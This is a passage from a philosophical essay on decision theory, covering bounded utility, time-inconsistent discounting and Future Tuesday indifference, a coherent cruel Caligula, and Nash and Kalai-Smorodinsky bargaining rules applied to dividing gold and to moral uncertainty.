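McGee also thought a limit on utility was unreasonable. He argued that it would require us to trade a thousand years of utter happiness, if they lay far enough in the future, for a Snickers bar today. (This assumes that the chocolate adds the same utility however happy the future is.) Arntzenius and his colleagues imagine a Methuselah who says he would take any chance of extra life, however small, over a dollar if it added enough years. He sounds perfectly sensible, but his utility must be unbounded. Russell and Isaacs agree that his preferences seem fine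 and the Snickers trade seems weird, but admit they are "not sure what to think".

### Which should give way?

DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues against starting from the choices we are confident about and adopting whichever theory produces them. Suppose a stranger proves to you that he is honest and asks for $5,000 that you would otherwise give to a malaria charity. In return, he will roll a trillion-sided die, and if it lands on seven, he will turn the accessible universe into a utopia. Most people feel sure that they shouldn't pay, and a limit on utility would explain why. But a utility function is supposed to represent how much you value things, so it should justify your choice, not the other way round. DiGiovanni recommends asking directly whether a utopia is a trillion times better than saving a life.

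DiGiovanni mentions Russell and Isaacs as an example of the better method, because they argue from a general principle rather than from a feeling about the stranger's offer. But he also suspects that most money-pump arguments are backwards in a different way, because they show that a pattern of choices has bad results without showing what is wrong with the values behind it. Russell and Isaacs defend their principle partly with an argument of this kind, so a utilitarian who accepts DiGiovanni's method could resist that argument.

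The utilitarian's best reason for her scale is that the billionth person's happiness is worth as much to him as the first person's is to her. Nothing in Lin's story suggests that he matters less, but it does cast doubt on how the utilitarian gambles. She could still believe that every happy life adds the same value, and choose between gambles using a bounded function of the number of happy people, n, such as n / (n + 1). She would still prefer more happy people to fewer whenever she knew the results for certain, and would only stop ranking gambles by the expected number of happy people.

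So the clash is better evidence against combining equal value with that way of gambling than against equal value itself. Many utilitarians would find the change hard to accept, since it would make their choices depend on distant populations, but they could keep their view of which worlds are better.

### The shape of the scale

The Countable Sure Thing Principle doesn't determine how to make the change, because countless bounded functions satisfy it. For example, the utilitarian could measure n in thousands of people or in units of 10¹⁰⁰ people. With the larger unit, she would make almost exactly the same choices as before in any situation she is likely to face. With the smaller one, if eight billion happy people already existed, she would refuse a one-in-a-million risk of losing them all, however many more people she stood to gain.

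The principle also applies regardless of what the scale measures. Suppose an agent's utility function is n / (n + 1), where n is the number of people in agony, in millions. The agent wants as much agony as possible, yet it satisfies the four axioms and the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Reversing all of an agent's preferences also doesn't affect whether it satisfies this principle, because the principle treats better and worse alike. If the agent that wants agony instead ranked gambles by the expected number of people in agony, it would violate the principle, as the total utilitarian does.

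## Consistent preferences that look wrong: discounting, Future Tuesdays and Caligula

A person's preferences can conflict with each other or with the ones she will have in ten years. A common cause of the second kind of conflict is discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the longer she has to wait for it.

### Impatience that reverses itself

Suppose Nina values rewards by this formula:

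value = reward / (1 + delay in years)

Suppose someone spends money on the day she gets it, so we can ignore interest. She prefers $100 now to $150 in a year, because the $150 is worth only $75 to her today. But if we delay both rewards by ten years, she prefers the $150.

| Years until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of $150 a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 12.5 |

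Economists call this hyperbolic discounting. Nina plans to wait for the larger reward as long as the smaller one is more than a year away. Once the smaller one is closer than that, she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new about either reward.

A trader can make money from this. If Nina is due to receive $100 in ten years, she will pay him $1 to change it to $150 in eleven years. When the ten years are up, she will pay him another $1 to switch back to $100 immediately. She ends up with the $100 she was originally due, but has paid the trader $2.

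If she foresees this, she can refuse the first swap. But suppose both swaps are free and the trader also sells a contract that makes the first one permanent. Nina would pay up to about $3.40 for the contract today. If she pays $3, she ends up $3 poorer than if she had made the first swap and declined the second.

This resembles the candidate paying the dean to keep a contract she already had, except that Nina's preferences change over time and the candidate's did not. At any one moment, Nina's preferences satisfy all four axioms. To rule out the change, we need a further requirement, which economists call time consistency: a preference between two dated rewards should not change merely because time has passed.

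Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, was reluctant to call people like Nina irrational. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in disagreeing with your future self, provided you take the disagreement into account. You can bind yourself in advance, as people do when they join a savings club that pays low interest. Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. If you can't bind yourself, you can choose the best plan that you will actually carry out. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, proved that a rational policy exists even for an agent that knows its discounting is inconsistent over time.

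Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He compared them to brothers who take turns controlling the income from an estate, each with his own favourites. The brother in charge might pay a lawyer to limit what his successor can do. The family loses the lawyer's fee, but neither brother has made a mistake by his own standards. The money pump doesn't show whether Nina is like this family, and lost her $3 to a disagreement between two people, or is one person throughout, who paid for something she could have had for nothing.

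### Constant rates

Strotz also worked out which kinds of discounting avoid these reversals. Write w(t) for the weight that someone gives to a reward t years away, with w(0) = 1. Today, she compares rewards in years 10 and 11 using w(10) and w(11). Ten years from now, those rewards will be zero years and one year away, so she will use w(0) and w(1). To be sure of making the same choice whatever the two rewards are, she needs

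w(11) / w(10) = w(1) / w(0).

The same must hold for every other pair of neighbouring years. So each extra year of waiting has to multiply the weight by the same number, k, which gives

w(t) = kᵗ.

Nina's formula fails this test because waiting through the coming year halves a reward's value, while waiting from year 10 to year 11 reduces it by only a twelfth. With a constant k, the passing of time multiplies all the weights by the same number, so her preferences stay the same, just as the traveller's preferences between cities did when the unit changed.

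But k can be any positive number. Suppose each year of waiting reduces a reward's value by 1% for Petra and by 50% for Ivan.

| | Value to Petra | Value to Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| $100 now | 100 | 100 |
| $150 in 1 year | 148.5 | 75 |
| $100 in 10 years | 90.4 | 0.098 |
| $150 in 11 years | 134.3 | 0.073 |

Petra always waits for the $150, and Ivan never does. Neither ever has to abandon a plan, so neither would pay for a contract binding them to one. Ivan would even take $1 today over $1,000 in ten years, and he would make the same choice for any other ten-year wait.

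*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) points out that economists adopted constant-rate discounting because it was easy to work with, not because rationality requires it. Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed the "arbitrariness" of his assumptions. Strotz's result gives a better reason to discount at a constant rate, if you discount by distance in time at all, but no reason to choose one rate over another.

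It also doesn't determine which rate Nina should adopt. She could adopt the constant rate that matches her discounting at the present moment, an option Strotz considers. Under her formula, she would then keep 1/e, or about 37%, of a reward's value per year, which would make her even less patient than Ivan. If she instead matched her discounting between years 10 and 11, she would keep about 92% a year and, like Petra, always wait for the $150. Both rates would make her consistent, but they lead to opposite decisions in the choice where she was inconsistent.

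Strotz asked why the discount rate at the present moment should be the right one, and didn't claim to know. On practical grounds, he was willing to trust a person's decisions about how to divide her money between future years, as long as those years didn't start too soon. This favours the patient repair, but it relies on the judgement that people see their interests more clearly from a distance, which someone like Ivan would reject.

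A consistent person doesn't necessarily look after her future better than an inconsistent one. Nina, whose plans keep changing, gives a reward thirty years away 1/31 of its full weight. Ivan, whose plans never change, gives it 1/2³⁰, or less than a billionth, so Nina gives the reward about 35 million times as much weight as he does. Strotz similarly concedes in a footnote that a spendthrift who keeps changing his plans may still behave more conservatively than a consistent planner with a low k.

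Some economists have objected to all discounting of this kind. William Stanley Jevons wrote that people of good sense discount the future only because it is uncertain. Strotz replied that anyone who finds discounting foolish must have had very strong training as a child. But if upbringing explains why Jevons disapproved of impatience, it may also explain why others tolerate it. Petra and Ivan are equally consistent, so whether Petra's rate is better than Ivan's depends on whether a pleasure matters less because it comes later.

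### Changes of mind that seem reasonable

Even people who discount at a constant rate can change their minds if that rate later changes. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies agents that use a constant rate within each plan but different rates for plans made at different times. A young man may realise from watching older people that his own rate will change in middle age. If he discounts like Petra at thirty and like Ivan at fifty, he will make patient plans and then break them. It would be harsh to call him irrational for this, because people's tastes change as they grow older and it isn't obvious that the thirty-year-old's should prevail.

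Nina's case looks worse because nothing about her changes except how close the rewards are. But most people have some preferences that change in the same way. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, discusses Derek Parfit's example of waking up in hospital with amnesia. The nurse has mixed up the records, so you know only that you either had a four-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people hope they have already had the four-hour one. Two days earlier, with both operations still ahead, they would have hoped for the shorter one.

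Dougherty argues that this bias towards the future leads to irrational behaviour. His character Victoria minds five hours of past pain only as much as one hour of future pain. On Saturday, she decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be her fair share. After five hours on Sunday, the pain is in the past and counts for only one hour, so she thinks she still owes four more. If she keeps recalculating, she won't be satisfied until she has worked for 25 hours.

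Victoria's reasoning is clearly bad, but her preference may not be the cause. She could be glad that the work is behind her and still measure her fair share by how hard it was at the time. Dougherty acknowledges that readers may be more confident that future bias is rational than that his premises are true, but he hopes that several such arguments together will reduce that confidence. Time consistency is currently more controversial than the ban on circular preferences, because it implies that almost everyone is irrational to feel relieved when an operation is over.

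### The man who ignores Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, because the fact that a pain will be on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

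In Parfit's version, the man does mind the pain once Tuesday comes. So on Monday he will pay to swap Wednesday's ache for Tuesday's agony, and on Tuesday he will pay to avoid it. His problem resembles Nina's but is worse. The philosopher Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes his earlier and later selves as being at war. On other days he arranges for his Tuesday self to suffer, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement.

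Richard Chappell replies to Street in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). He says it is almost as if a new agent takes over the man's body every Tuesday. If so, some of our discomfort may be moral, because the man who schedules the agony is leaving it for someone else to suffer.

This man's preferences violate time consistency, but he could satisfy it in two ways. He could start to care about future Tuesdays, or he could stop caring about pain when Tuesday comes. Most people would recommend the first change. The second also removes every conflict between his Monday and Tuesday preferences, but it leaves him indifferent to agony every Tuesday.

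David Sobel has proposed a principle that would favour the sensible repair: if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. On Tuesday the man will have a reason to avoid agony, so he already has one on Monday. The principle doesn't refer to pain or days of the week, so it looks like a consistency requirement.

Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, objects that Sobel's defence of the principle that future concerns give us reasons now is circular. Sobel says that people who follow the principle serve their own concerns, but this assumes that future concerns should count now, which is the point in dispute. The principle also has odd results. Suppose a scholar knows that he will lose all his intellectual interests and care only about getting rich. He doesn't find such a life attractive now, yet the principle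 gives him a reason to start preparing for it.

Sobel's principle can't help if the man won't mind the pain on Tuesday either. Street defends this stable version, in which his preferences never change, so he never pays to reverse a decision. Strotz's result doesn't exclude him, because it covers only weights that depend on how far away something is. Strotz gives the example of champagne on 26 September, which he may value more because it is his birthday. That extra weight stays the same as the day approaches. Someone can give calendar dates any weights he likes, including zero for every Tuesday, and always stick to his plans.

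Street, who calls this man Indy, argues that he is not so obviously irrational if we imagine him in detail. He feels the pain on Tuesday but doesn't care about it, so he may be calm throughout. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. In Street's story, Indy is naturally like this, perhaps because of a strange evolutionary history. If pain is awful because we mind it, he is sensible to schedule his operations for the day when he won't mind.

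Chappell objects that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays as such. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped caring about pain. His detachment doesn't depend on knowing what day it is, and merely occurs on Tuesdays. So he may just have the ordinary preference to suffer as little as possible.

To remove this excuse, Chappell proposes a third reading. The man's psychology is the same every day, and his indifference depends on the idea of Tuesday. If he wrongly believes that it is Wednesday, pain feels as agonising to him as to anyone. Now offer him a choice between two sessions in an experience machine, a device that can produce any experience:

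- On Tuesday, the machine will make him suffer intensely, and we will first convince him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine will make him suffer moderately.

A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays chooses the Tuesday session. Chappell asks which session Indy would choose. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and Street has not defended a man who is truly indifferent to it. If he chooses Tuesday, he accepts real agony because of the name of a day, and he no longer seems reasonable.

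This is a good objection to Street's attempt to make the man look sensible, but a much weaker argument that he is inconsistent. The man who chooses the Tuesday session gives no weight to suffering on Tuesdays and full weight to suffering on other days, and he does so before, during and after the session. In the machine he will want the pain to stop, but only because we have deceived him about the date. Chappell concludes that true indifference to Tuesdays is as irrational as ever, but acknowledges that he is appealing to intuition.

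Street could accept the conclusion that the man would choose the agony. Shemmer lists her among the philosophers who think that, apart from reasons about means, only a person's present desires give him reasons. On that view, someone who doesn't care about suffering on Tuesdays has no reason to avoid it unless something else he cares about gives him one. Most of us find the man's choice bizarre and would want to stop him. But to call it irrational, we have to say that the day of the week can't affect how much a pain matters. This is a substantive requirement, of the kind Broome thought moderate Humeans could not accept.

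### The coherent Caligula

In *Morality as consistency in living*, Gibbard (1999) imagines a coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula aims at the suffering of others, and his preferences are consistent. The essay discusses lectures by Christine Korsgaard, who tries to derive morality from what an agent must accept in order to act at all.

Gibbard's Caligula plans better than the historical one, who was probably far from coherent and whose own guards murdered him before he had ruled for four years. Gibbard's character prefers more suffering to less and chooses effective means. If an adviser tells him that a massacre today would provoke a revolt and cut short a much longer reign of terror, he waits. His utility function could simply add up other people's pain. Because the number of possible victims is limited, and so is the amount each can suffer,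 he doesn't face the paradoxes of unbounded utility.

Caligula is a harder case for a consistency theorist than the Tuesday man. The Tuesday man already cares about his pain on six days out of seven, so we can appeal to that concern and ask him why the seventh is different. Caligula wants everyone else to suffer every day, and all his choices reflect that desire, so he makes no exception that we could ask him to explain.

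Street makes the Tuesday man look better by supposing that he doesn't mind the pain, and so doesn't really suffer. That doesn't help with Caligula either, because his victims do mind, which is why he tortures them. In Parfit's original story, the person who suffers on Tuesday is the one who made the choice, so his later objections are part of the same life. But the objections of Caligula's victims are not part of his preference system. He knows how much they hate what he does to them, but he doesn't share their wish that it would stop.

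A human being who enjoyed cruelty would probably also have friends he didn't want to hurt, or moments of shame, and these could conflict with his main aim. But the consistency theorist needs every possible agent with this aim to have some hidden conflict, and human psychology can't establish that.

If the real Caligula had some affection for his friends, resolving the conflict between that affection and his cruelty might also make him worse. Suppose he sometimes builds a torture chamber and then, in a fit of pity, pays to have it pulled down. A philosopher who persuades him to stop wasting money gives him a reason to drop either the cruelty or the pity. If he drops the pity, he becomes more consistent and more people suffer.

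### Are arbitrary distinctions irrational?

Perhaps the axioms are too weak, and we should add a rule against arbitrary distinctions. A preference would be irrational if it treated two things differently without a relevant difference between them. This would explain what is wrong with the Tuesday man, since agony on a Tuesday is just like agony on a Wednesday. The rule also has some appeal as a rule of reasoning. A teacher who gave better marks to essays she read on a Thursday could not defend this to her students by showing that she had done it consistently for years.

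It is hard to decide which differences are relevant. The teacher can tell because marks are supposed to reflect the quality of the essays, but ultimate preferences have no assigned purpose like that. Someone who keeps the Sabbath treats one day in seven differently from the others. She may explain that God commanded it, whereas the Tuesday man has no such explanation. But an atheist will think her explanation false, and Strotz valued champagne more on his birthday without any religious reason. If personal significance is enough to make a date matter, the Tuesday man can claim it too.

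Many common preferences can also be called arbitrary. Most people care more about their own careers than about strangers' careers. An impartial utilitarian may see no relevant difference between the two, while an egoist will think this difference matters more than any other. If the rule against arbitrariness specifies which differences are relevant, the utilitarian and the egoist will disagree about what it should specify. The rule could instead let each person decide, but then the Tuesday man will count Tuesdays as relevant and the rule will permit his preference.

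Dougherty interprets David Brink's criticisms of the bias towards the future as charges of arbitrariness. Brink notes that we have the bias about pleasure and pain but not about everything. He might prefer a small disgrace in the future to a larger one in the past. We also lack the bias about the pains of other people who aren't immediately present. These observations are fair, but they don't determine what we should change. We could stop discounting our own past pains, or start discounting everyone's. Caspar Hare, who found a similar mismatch between our concern for people nearby and people far away, concluded that we should be biased towards the future for all of them.

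Measuring simplicity would not avoid such disputes, because the length of a goal's description depends on the language we use. The idea is that perhaps rational people should prefer simpler goals, as scientists prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. In English, "less pain" is shorter than "less pain, except on Tuesdays". But suppose a language has no general word for pain, only the word "dolor" for pain on any day but Tuesday. In that language, the Tuesday man wants less dolor, and everyone else needs a longer phrase to say what they want. Objecting that "dolor" is an artificial category assumes that the day makes no real difference to pain, which the simplicity test was supposed to show.

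Simplicity is also a strange requirement for values. Someone who cares about her children, honesty, old churches and good coffee, and trades them against one another, has much more complicated preferences than the agent that wants only paperclips. A scientist has a reason to prefer simple theories if they are more likely to be true or to make good predictions. It is hard to see a similar reason to prefer simple goals unless there are facts about value for preferences to match.

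Even if we could agree on what counts as arbitrary, a rule against arbitrary distinctions would barely constrain Caligula. His aim is simple, and he applies it to every victim on every day. The only distinction he draws is between himself and other people, and most of us draw it too. If he gave it up, he would want to suffer with everyone else, which would not help his victims. A kind ruler who wanted as little suffering as possible for others would draw the same distinction, so the rule would have to treat the two rulers alike.

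Suppose Caligula decides to spare everyone on Tuesdays, only because they are Tuesdays. He becomes less rational by the standard used to judge Parfit's man irrational, even though his subjects now get one day a week without torture.

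## Two agents with different utilities divide a resource

None of the consistency requirements so far favours a kind ruler over Caligula. But agents who want different things often have to share something, and the terms they agree on might give them a common standard. Bargaining theory, which the mathematician John Nash founded in 1950, studies such agreements. It starts from the agreements the parties could make, each party's utility for each agreement, and the disagreement point, what each party gets if they fail to agree. We might be able to use it to compare one agent's utility with another's, or to show that agents with some preference systems do better than others when they bargain.

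### Three ways to divide a kilogram of gold

Paula and Simon can have a kilogram of gold if they agree on how to divide it. If they don't, neither gets any. Paula receives x kilograms and Simon the rest, and their utilities are

Paula: x
Simon: √(1 − x)

If Paula and Simon fail to agree, both get nothing. Paula values every gram of gold equally. Simon values each extra gram less than the one before, which makes him cautious. He is indifferent between 250 grams for certain and an even chance of all the gold or none, while Paula would need 500 grams to give up that gamble.

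An agreement is Pareto optimal if neither party can gain without the other losing. Every division that uses up the gold is Pareto optimal, even one that gives Paula all of it, so the agents need another rule to choose among these divisions.

Nash's rule is to maximise the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, which here is

x · √(1 − x).

The square of this, x²(1 − x), is largest at the same x. Its slope is 2x − 3x², which is zero at x = 2/3. So Paula gets 667 grams and Simon gets 333.

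Nash proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, set out:

- Scale invariance: rescaling one party's utilities does not change the agreement.
- Pareto optimality: no other agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions get equal utility.
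- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an agreement that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving both parties the same fraction of the most they could hope for. Paula and Simon could each get at most 1, so their utilities must be equal:

x = √(1 − x), which means x² + x − 1 = 0 and x ≈ 0.618.

This rule keeps Nash's first three axioms but replaces the last with monotonicity. Roughly, if Simon's options improve while the most Paula could get stays the same, he should not end up worse off.

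They could also maximise the sum of their utilities, x + √(1 − x). The slope is 1 − 1/(2√(1 − x)), which is zero when √(1 − x) = 1/2, so x = 0.75. This rule is not scale invariant. In its favour, *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* cites Roger Myerson's 1981 proof that it is the only rule with time independence. This means that if Paula and Simon don't yet know which of several things they will divide, the sum rule gives the same result whether they agree now or wait until they find out.

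### Which axioms to keep

Independence and monotonicity both sound reasonable, but they conflict. Suppose a new law forbids Paula to take more than 700 grams. Under Nash's rule this makes no difference, since she was only going to get 667. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, her highest possible utility falls to 0.7, so x/0.7 must equal √(1 − x), and her share drops from 618 grams to 497. She loses 121 grams because the law ruled out divisions that neither rule would have chosen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, mention the defence that a party's highest possible gain affects what it aspires to.

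Nash's rule has its own odd results. Kalai and Kalai (2011) recall that Kalai and Smorodinsky criticised it for violating monotonicity. Suppose Paula and Simon are choosing a joint project, and can draw lots between projects if they like:

| | Paula's utility | Simon's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | 1 | 0 |
| Farm | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Shop | 0 | 1 |

Nash's rule selects the farm. Now suppose the mine becomes much more pleasant for Simon and would give him 0.7. The rule now selects the mine, because 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75. Simon gets 0.7 instead of 0.75, although the only change was that the mine became better for him. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, they would draw lots between the mine and the shop, and each would have an expected utility of about 0.77.

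Bargainers are unlikely to settle this by thinking about axioms. Nalebuff (2019) describes a negotiation with a partner 2,000 times the size of his side. The partner could buy ingredients so cheaply that a deal would save $5 million. He observes that when two ways of looking at a division give different results, each side picks the one that favours it. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which division a society could most easily sustain as a norm if people can break norms but lose something by doing so. Depending on the technological assumptions, the answer is Nash's rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, an equal split of the money, or something else. This variation may explain why different societies have different customs, but it doesn't identify one rule that all rational agents must accept.

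### Doubling Simon's numbers

The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so we can double all of Simon's utilities without changing his preferences. The product of the gains doubles for every division, so Nash's rule still gives x = 0.667. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses only fractions of each party's maximum, so it still gives 0.618. But the sum becomes

x + 2√(1 − x),

which falls as x rises from 0, so Simon now gets all the gold.

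To add Paula's and Simon's utilities, we have to know how many of his units equal one of hers. We can't learn this from their preferences, but we might learn it from other facts. If we knew that gold gave Simon twice as much pleasure as it gave Paula, and we wanted to maximize total pleasure, it would be reasonable to double his numbers. But that would rely on facts about their feelings, not on the consistency of their choices, and it would assume that pleasure is what matters.

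A common way around this is to set the utility of each person's best outcome to 1 and their worst to 0 before adding. This prevents anyone from gaining by doubling their numbers, but it gives a person who would be mildly pleased by the gold the same influence as one who needs it to pay for an operation. Counting everyone's range equally may be fair in an election, where nobody can check how much a voter cares, but it is still a decision about how to treat people and doesn't follow from the axioms of expected utility.

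### If the talks fail

Suppose Simon's aunt will give him 250 grams of gold if the talks fail. His disagreement utility is then 0.5, and Nash's rule maximises

x · (√(1 − x) − 0.5).

With s = √(1 − x), this becomes (1 − s²)(s − 0.5), which is largest when 3s² − s − 1 = 0. Then s ≈ 0.768 and x ≈ 0.41. Paula's share falls from 667 grams to 411 because Simon now has less to lose by walking away, even though he likes gold no more than before.

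Simon could achieve something similar with a threat. Suppose he has no aunt but can credibly threaten to smash Paula's car if the talks fail, which would leave her with a utility of −1. The product is then (x + 1) · √(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/3. The threat reverses their original shares without Simon having to carry it out.

| Paula's share under each rule | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Sum |
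|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.75 |
| Simon's utilities doubled | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0 |
| Simon's aunt gives him 250 grams if talks fail | 0.411 | 0.406 | 0.75 |
| Simon smashes Paula's car if talks fail | 0.333 | 0.464 | 0.75 |

The sum rule ignores the disagreement point, so Simon's threat gains him nothing. But when he has an aunt, the rule gives him exactly the 0.5 he would get by walking away, so he has no reason to sign. The other two rules always give both parties a reason to agree here, but only because they take account of how well each party would do without a deal and who can hurt whom. That helps if we want to predict what people will agree to, but to know what Paula deserves, we first have to ask whether Simon is entitled to make the threat.

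### An exchange rate between utilities

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong author Diffractor, builds on an attempt to show that several of these ideas are special cases of one another. That attempt starts from games in which people can pay each other, for which Kalai and Kalai proposed a rule called the cooperative-competitive value.

Suppose two hot-dog sellers can each work at the beach or the airport. The better seller, working alone, makes $200 at the beach or $100 at the airport, and the other makes half as much. If both choose the same place, each makes half of what they would make there alone. They earn the most together, $250, if the better seller works at the beach and the other works at the airport. If each cared only about being ahead of the other, both would go to the beach, and the better seller would be $50 ahead. The rule is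 to earn the $250 and divide it so that the better seller is still $50 ahead, which gives the better seller $150 and the other $100. The better seller therefore works at the beach and pays $50 to the other, who works at the airport.

For larger groups, the rule becomes a version of the Shapley value, which gives each member the average of what they would add by joining the group, taken over every possible order of joining.

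Near any division, moving a gram of gold from Paula to Simon trades some of her utility for some of his. Paula and Simon have no money, but Diffractor's idea is to treat the rate of this trade as a price. At x = 0.75, one unit of his utility trades for one unit of hers. She gains 0.75 from the agreement and he gains 0.5, so she would owe him something. At x = 2/3, one unit of his utility trades for about 1.155 units of hers, so his gain of 0.577 is worth 0.667, the same as hers, and neither owes the other anything. This happens only at Nash's division. The economist John Harsanyi had reached an equivalent result in 1963 with a different argument.

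This result gives us a rate at which to compare Paula's utility with Simon's. But we find the rate by working out the bargain, so we can't use it to judge whether the bargain is fair. When Simon's aunt makes her offer, the rate rises from 1.155 to 1.535, but a unit of his utility hasn't become more valuable in any morally relevant sense.

Diffractor mainly worries about threats. Under the cooperative-competitive rule, someone who gains a way to do you $1,000 of harm, at no cost to himself, can demand $500 not to use it. Diffractor traces this to the assumption that having more options never makes a party worse off, and rejects that assumption using the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because the other driver has to swerve. If we give him a wheel, the other driver can demand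 that he swerve sometimes.

Diffractor suggests counting only fallback plans that each party would want to carry out, given the other's plan, if the talks failed. Smashing the car would then not count if it took Simon even a little effort. One commenter replies that a driver with a steering wheel can still adopt a policy of going straight, and that this would be the right policy if it got him the best result. The suggestion also leaves many fallback plans with no rule for choosing among them, and Diffractor treats the problem as open.

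### Does the better bargainer have better preferences?

Under Nash's rule, Simon gets 333 grams of gold, half as much as Paula, purely because of the shape of his utility function, so we can't conclude that her preferences are more successful. If Simon also valued every gram equally, the product would be x(1 − x) and each of them would get 500 grams. (The sum would be 1 for every division, so the sum rule would give no answer.)

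This shape matters because holding out for more gold risks getting none. The economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested in 1930 that the party less willing to take this risk gives way. Suppose Paula demands two thirds of the gold and Simon demands half. Paula would rather insist than accept half if the chance of getting nothing is below 25%, since 0.75 × 2/3 = 1/2. Simon would rather insist than accept a third only if that chance is below about 18%, so he gives way.

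Simon could therefore gain by becoming more like Paula. If he hired a negotiator who valued every gram equally, and Paula bargained with the negotiator as an equal, he would get 500 grams, which is better by his own utility function. Paula's attitude would help him bargain, but that doesn't show she is right about how much gold is worth.

The rules also don't depend on what the gold is for. Under Nash's rule, Paula gets two thirds whether she wants to build a hospital and Simon wants to build a torture chamber, or the other way around.

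The Ultimatum Game gives similar results with simpler arithmetic. One player proposes how to divide $100, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. When the proposer cares only about money, a responder who will accept anything can expect an offer of a dollar, while one known to refuse anything below $40 will get $40. But if the responder insists on $60 and the proposer also insists on keeping $60, both get nothing. How well a stubborn player does depends on whom she meets, so we can't use her winnings to rank her above a player who accepts anything.

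### Where fairness fits in

*Conceptual problems with utility functions*, a 2018 LessWrong post, uses the Ultimatum Game to argue that an agent's values cannot all be in its utility function. Many outcomes of the game are Pareto optimal, and the post claims that there is no answer to what two "perfectly rational" players would do. Real people choose between these outcomes using fairness, which is one of their values, and those who refuse low offers usually say that the offers are unfair. If we write fairness and everything else the players care about into the payoffs, we get a different game, which may again have several possible outcomes, and the players will need some further value to choose between them. The post concludes that human values are partly a matter of how people decide, as well as which outcomes they prefer.

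One commenter answered that the game is hard because each player's best choice depends on the other's, and that this difficulty has nothing to do with utility functions. The commenter added that selfish players would at most imitate fairness, to avoid having their offers refused, and that players who really care about fairness can include it in their utilities. The post's author replied that a player can just act without working out what the other will do, and that it would be silly to call this irrational when the supposedly rational calculation never ends.

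Two agents' utility functions don't always determine how they divide a resource, but whatever else affects the division need not be a value. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both do well if they both keep left or both keep right. They can follow a custom about which side to take without caring about the custom for its own sake. People who divide $100 equally might be doing much the same thing. A commenter pointed out that the outcome also depends on how well the players can predict each other, which we don't normally count as part of their values.

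A commenter then said that fair-minded agents sometimes do better than others, and the author asked how we could compare agents with different values. The commenter suggested that the comparison makes sense when two agents' utility functions are almost identical. The author replied that caring about fairness is too large a difference to ignore.

This is a good question, and we can see why by comparing three responders:

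| Responder | Gets | Gain by her own utility |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only money and accepts anything | $1 | 1 |
| Wants only money but has bound herself to refuse less than $40 | $40 | 40 |
| Also dislikes getting less than the proposer | $40 | 0 |

Suppose the third responder's utility is the money she gets minus twice the amount by which the proposer's share exceeds hers. If she accepts $40, the proposer gets $60, so her utility is 40 − 2 × 20 = 0, the same as if she refused. She will refuse anything lower. She gets as much money as the responder who has bound herself, but by her own utility function she is no better off than if she had not played.

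We can compare the first two responders because they want the same thing. We can also say the third is richer than the first. But to say the third did better, we have to decide whether to count dollars or the satisfaction of preferences. If we count satisfaction, we again need a way to compare one person's units of utility with another's.

### Bargaining among moral theories

Philosophers have also applied bargaining to a single person who can't decide between moral theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that the theories bargain with each other over what the person should do, and give each theory a weight, p, equal to her confidence in it. With two theories, she maximises

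(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u is how choiceworthy an option is according to each theory and d is the theory's disagreement point. The weights have a large effect. If we gave Simon twice Paula's weight in the original problem, the product would be x(1 − x) and they would share the gold equally.

This method avoids comparing the theories' scales. If someone barely believes a religion according to which saving a soul is a trillion times more important than saving a life, that religion can't dominate their decisions, because multiplying its scores by a trillion makes no difference. The drawback is that the person can't give a theory more influence when more is at stake according to that theory than according to its rival.

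It is less clear what it would mean for theories to fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider giving each theory its worst result, letting a randomly chosen theory decide, or doing nothing. The choice matters in their example of Abdullah, who has to choose between four grant applications. Suppose he is equally confident in two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans:

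| Application | All animals | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

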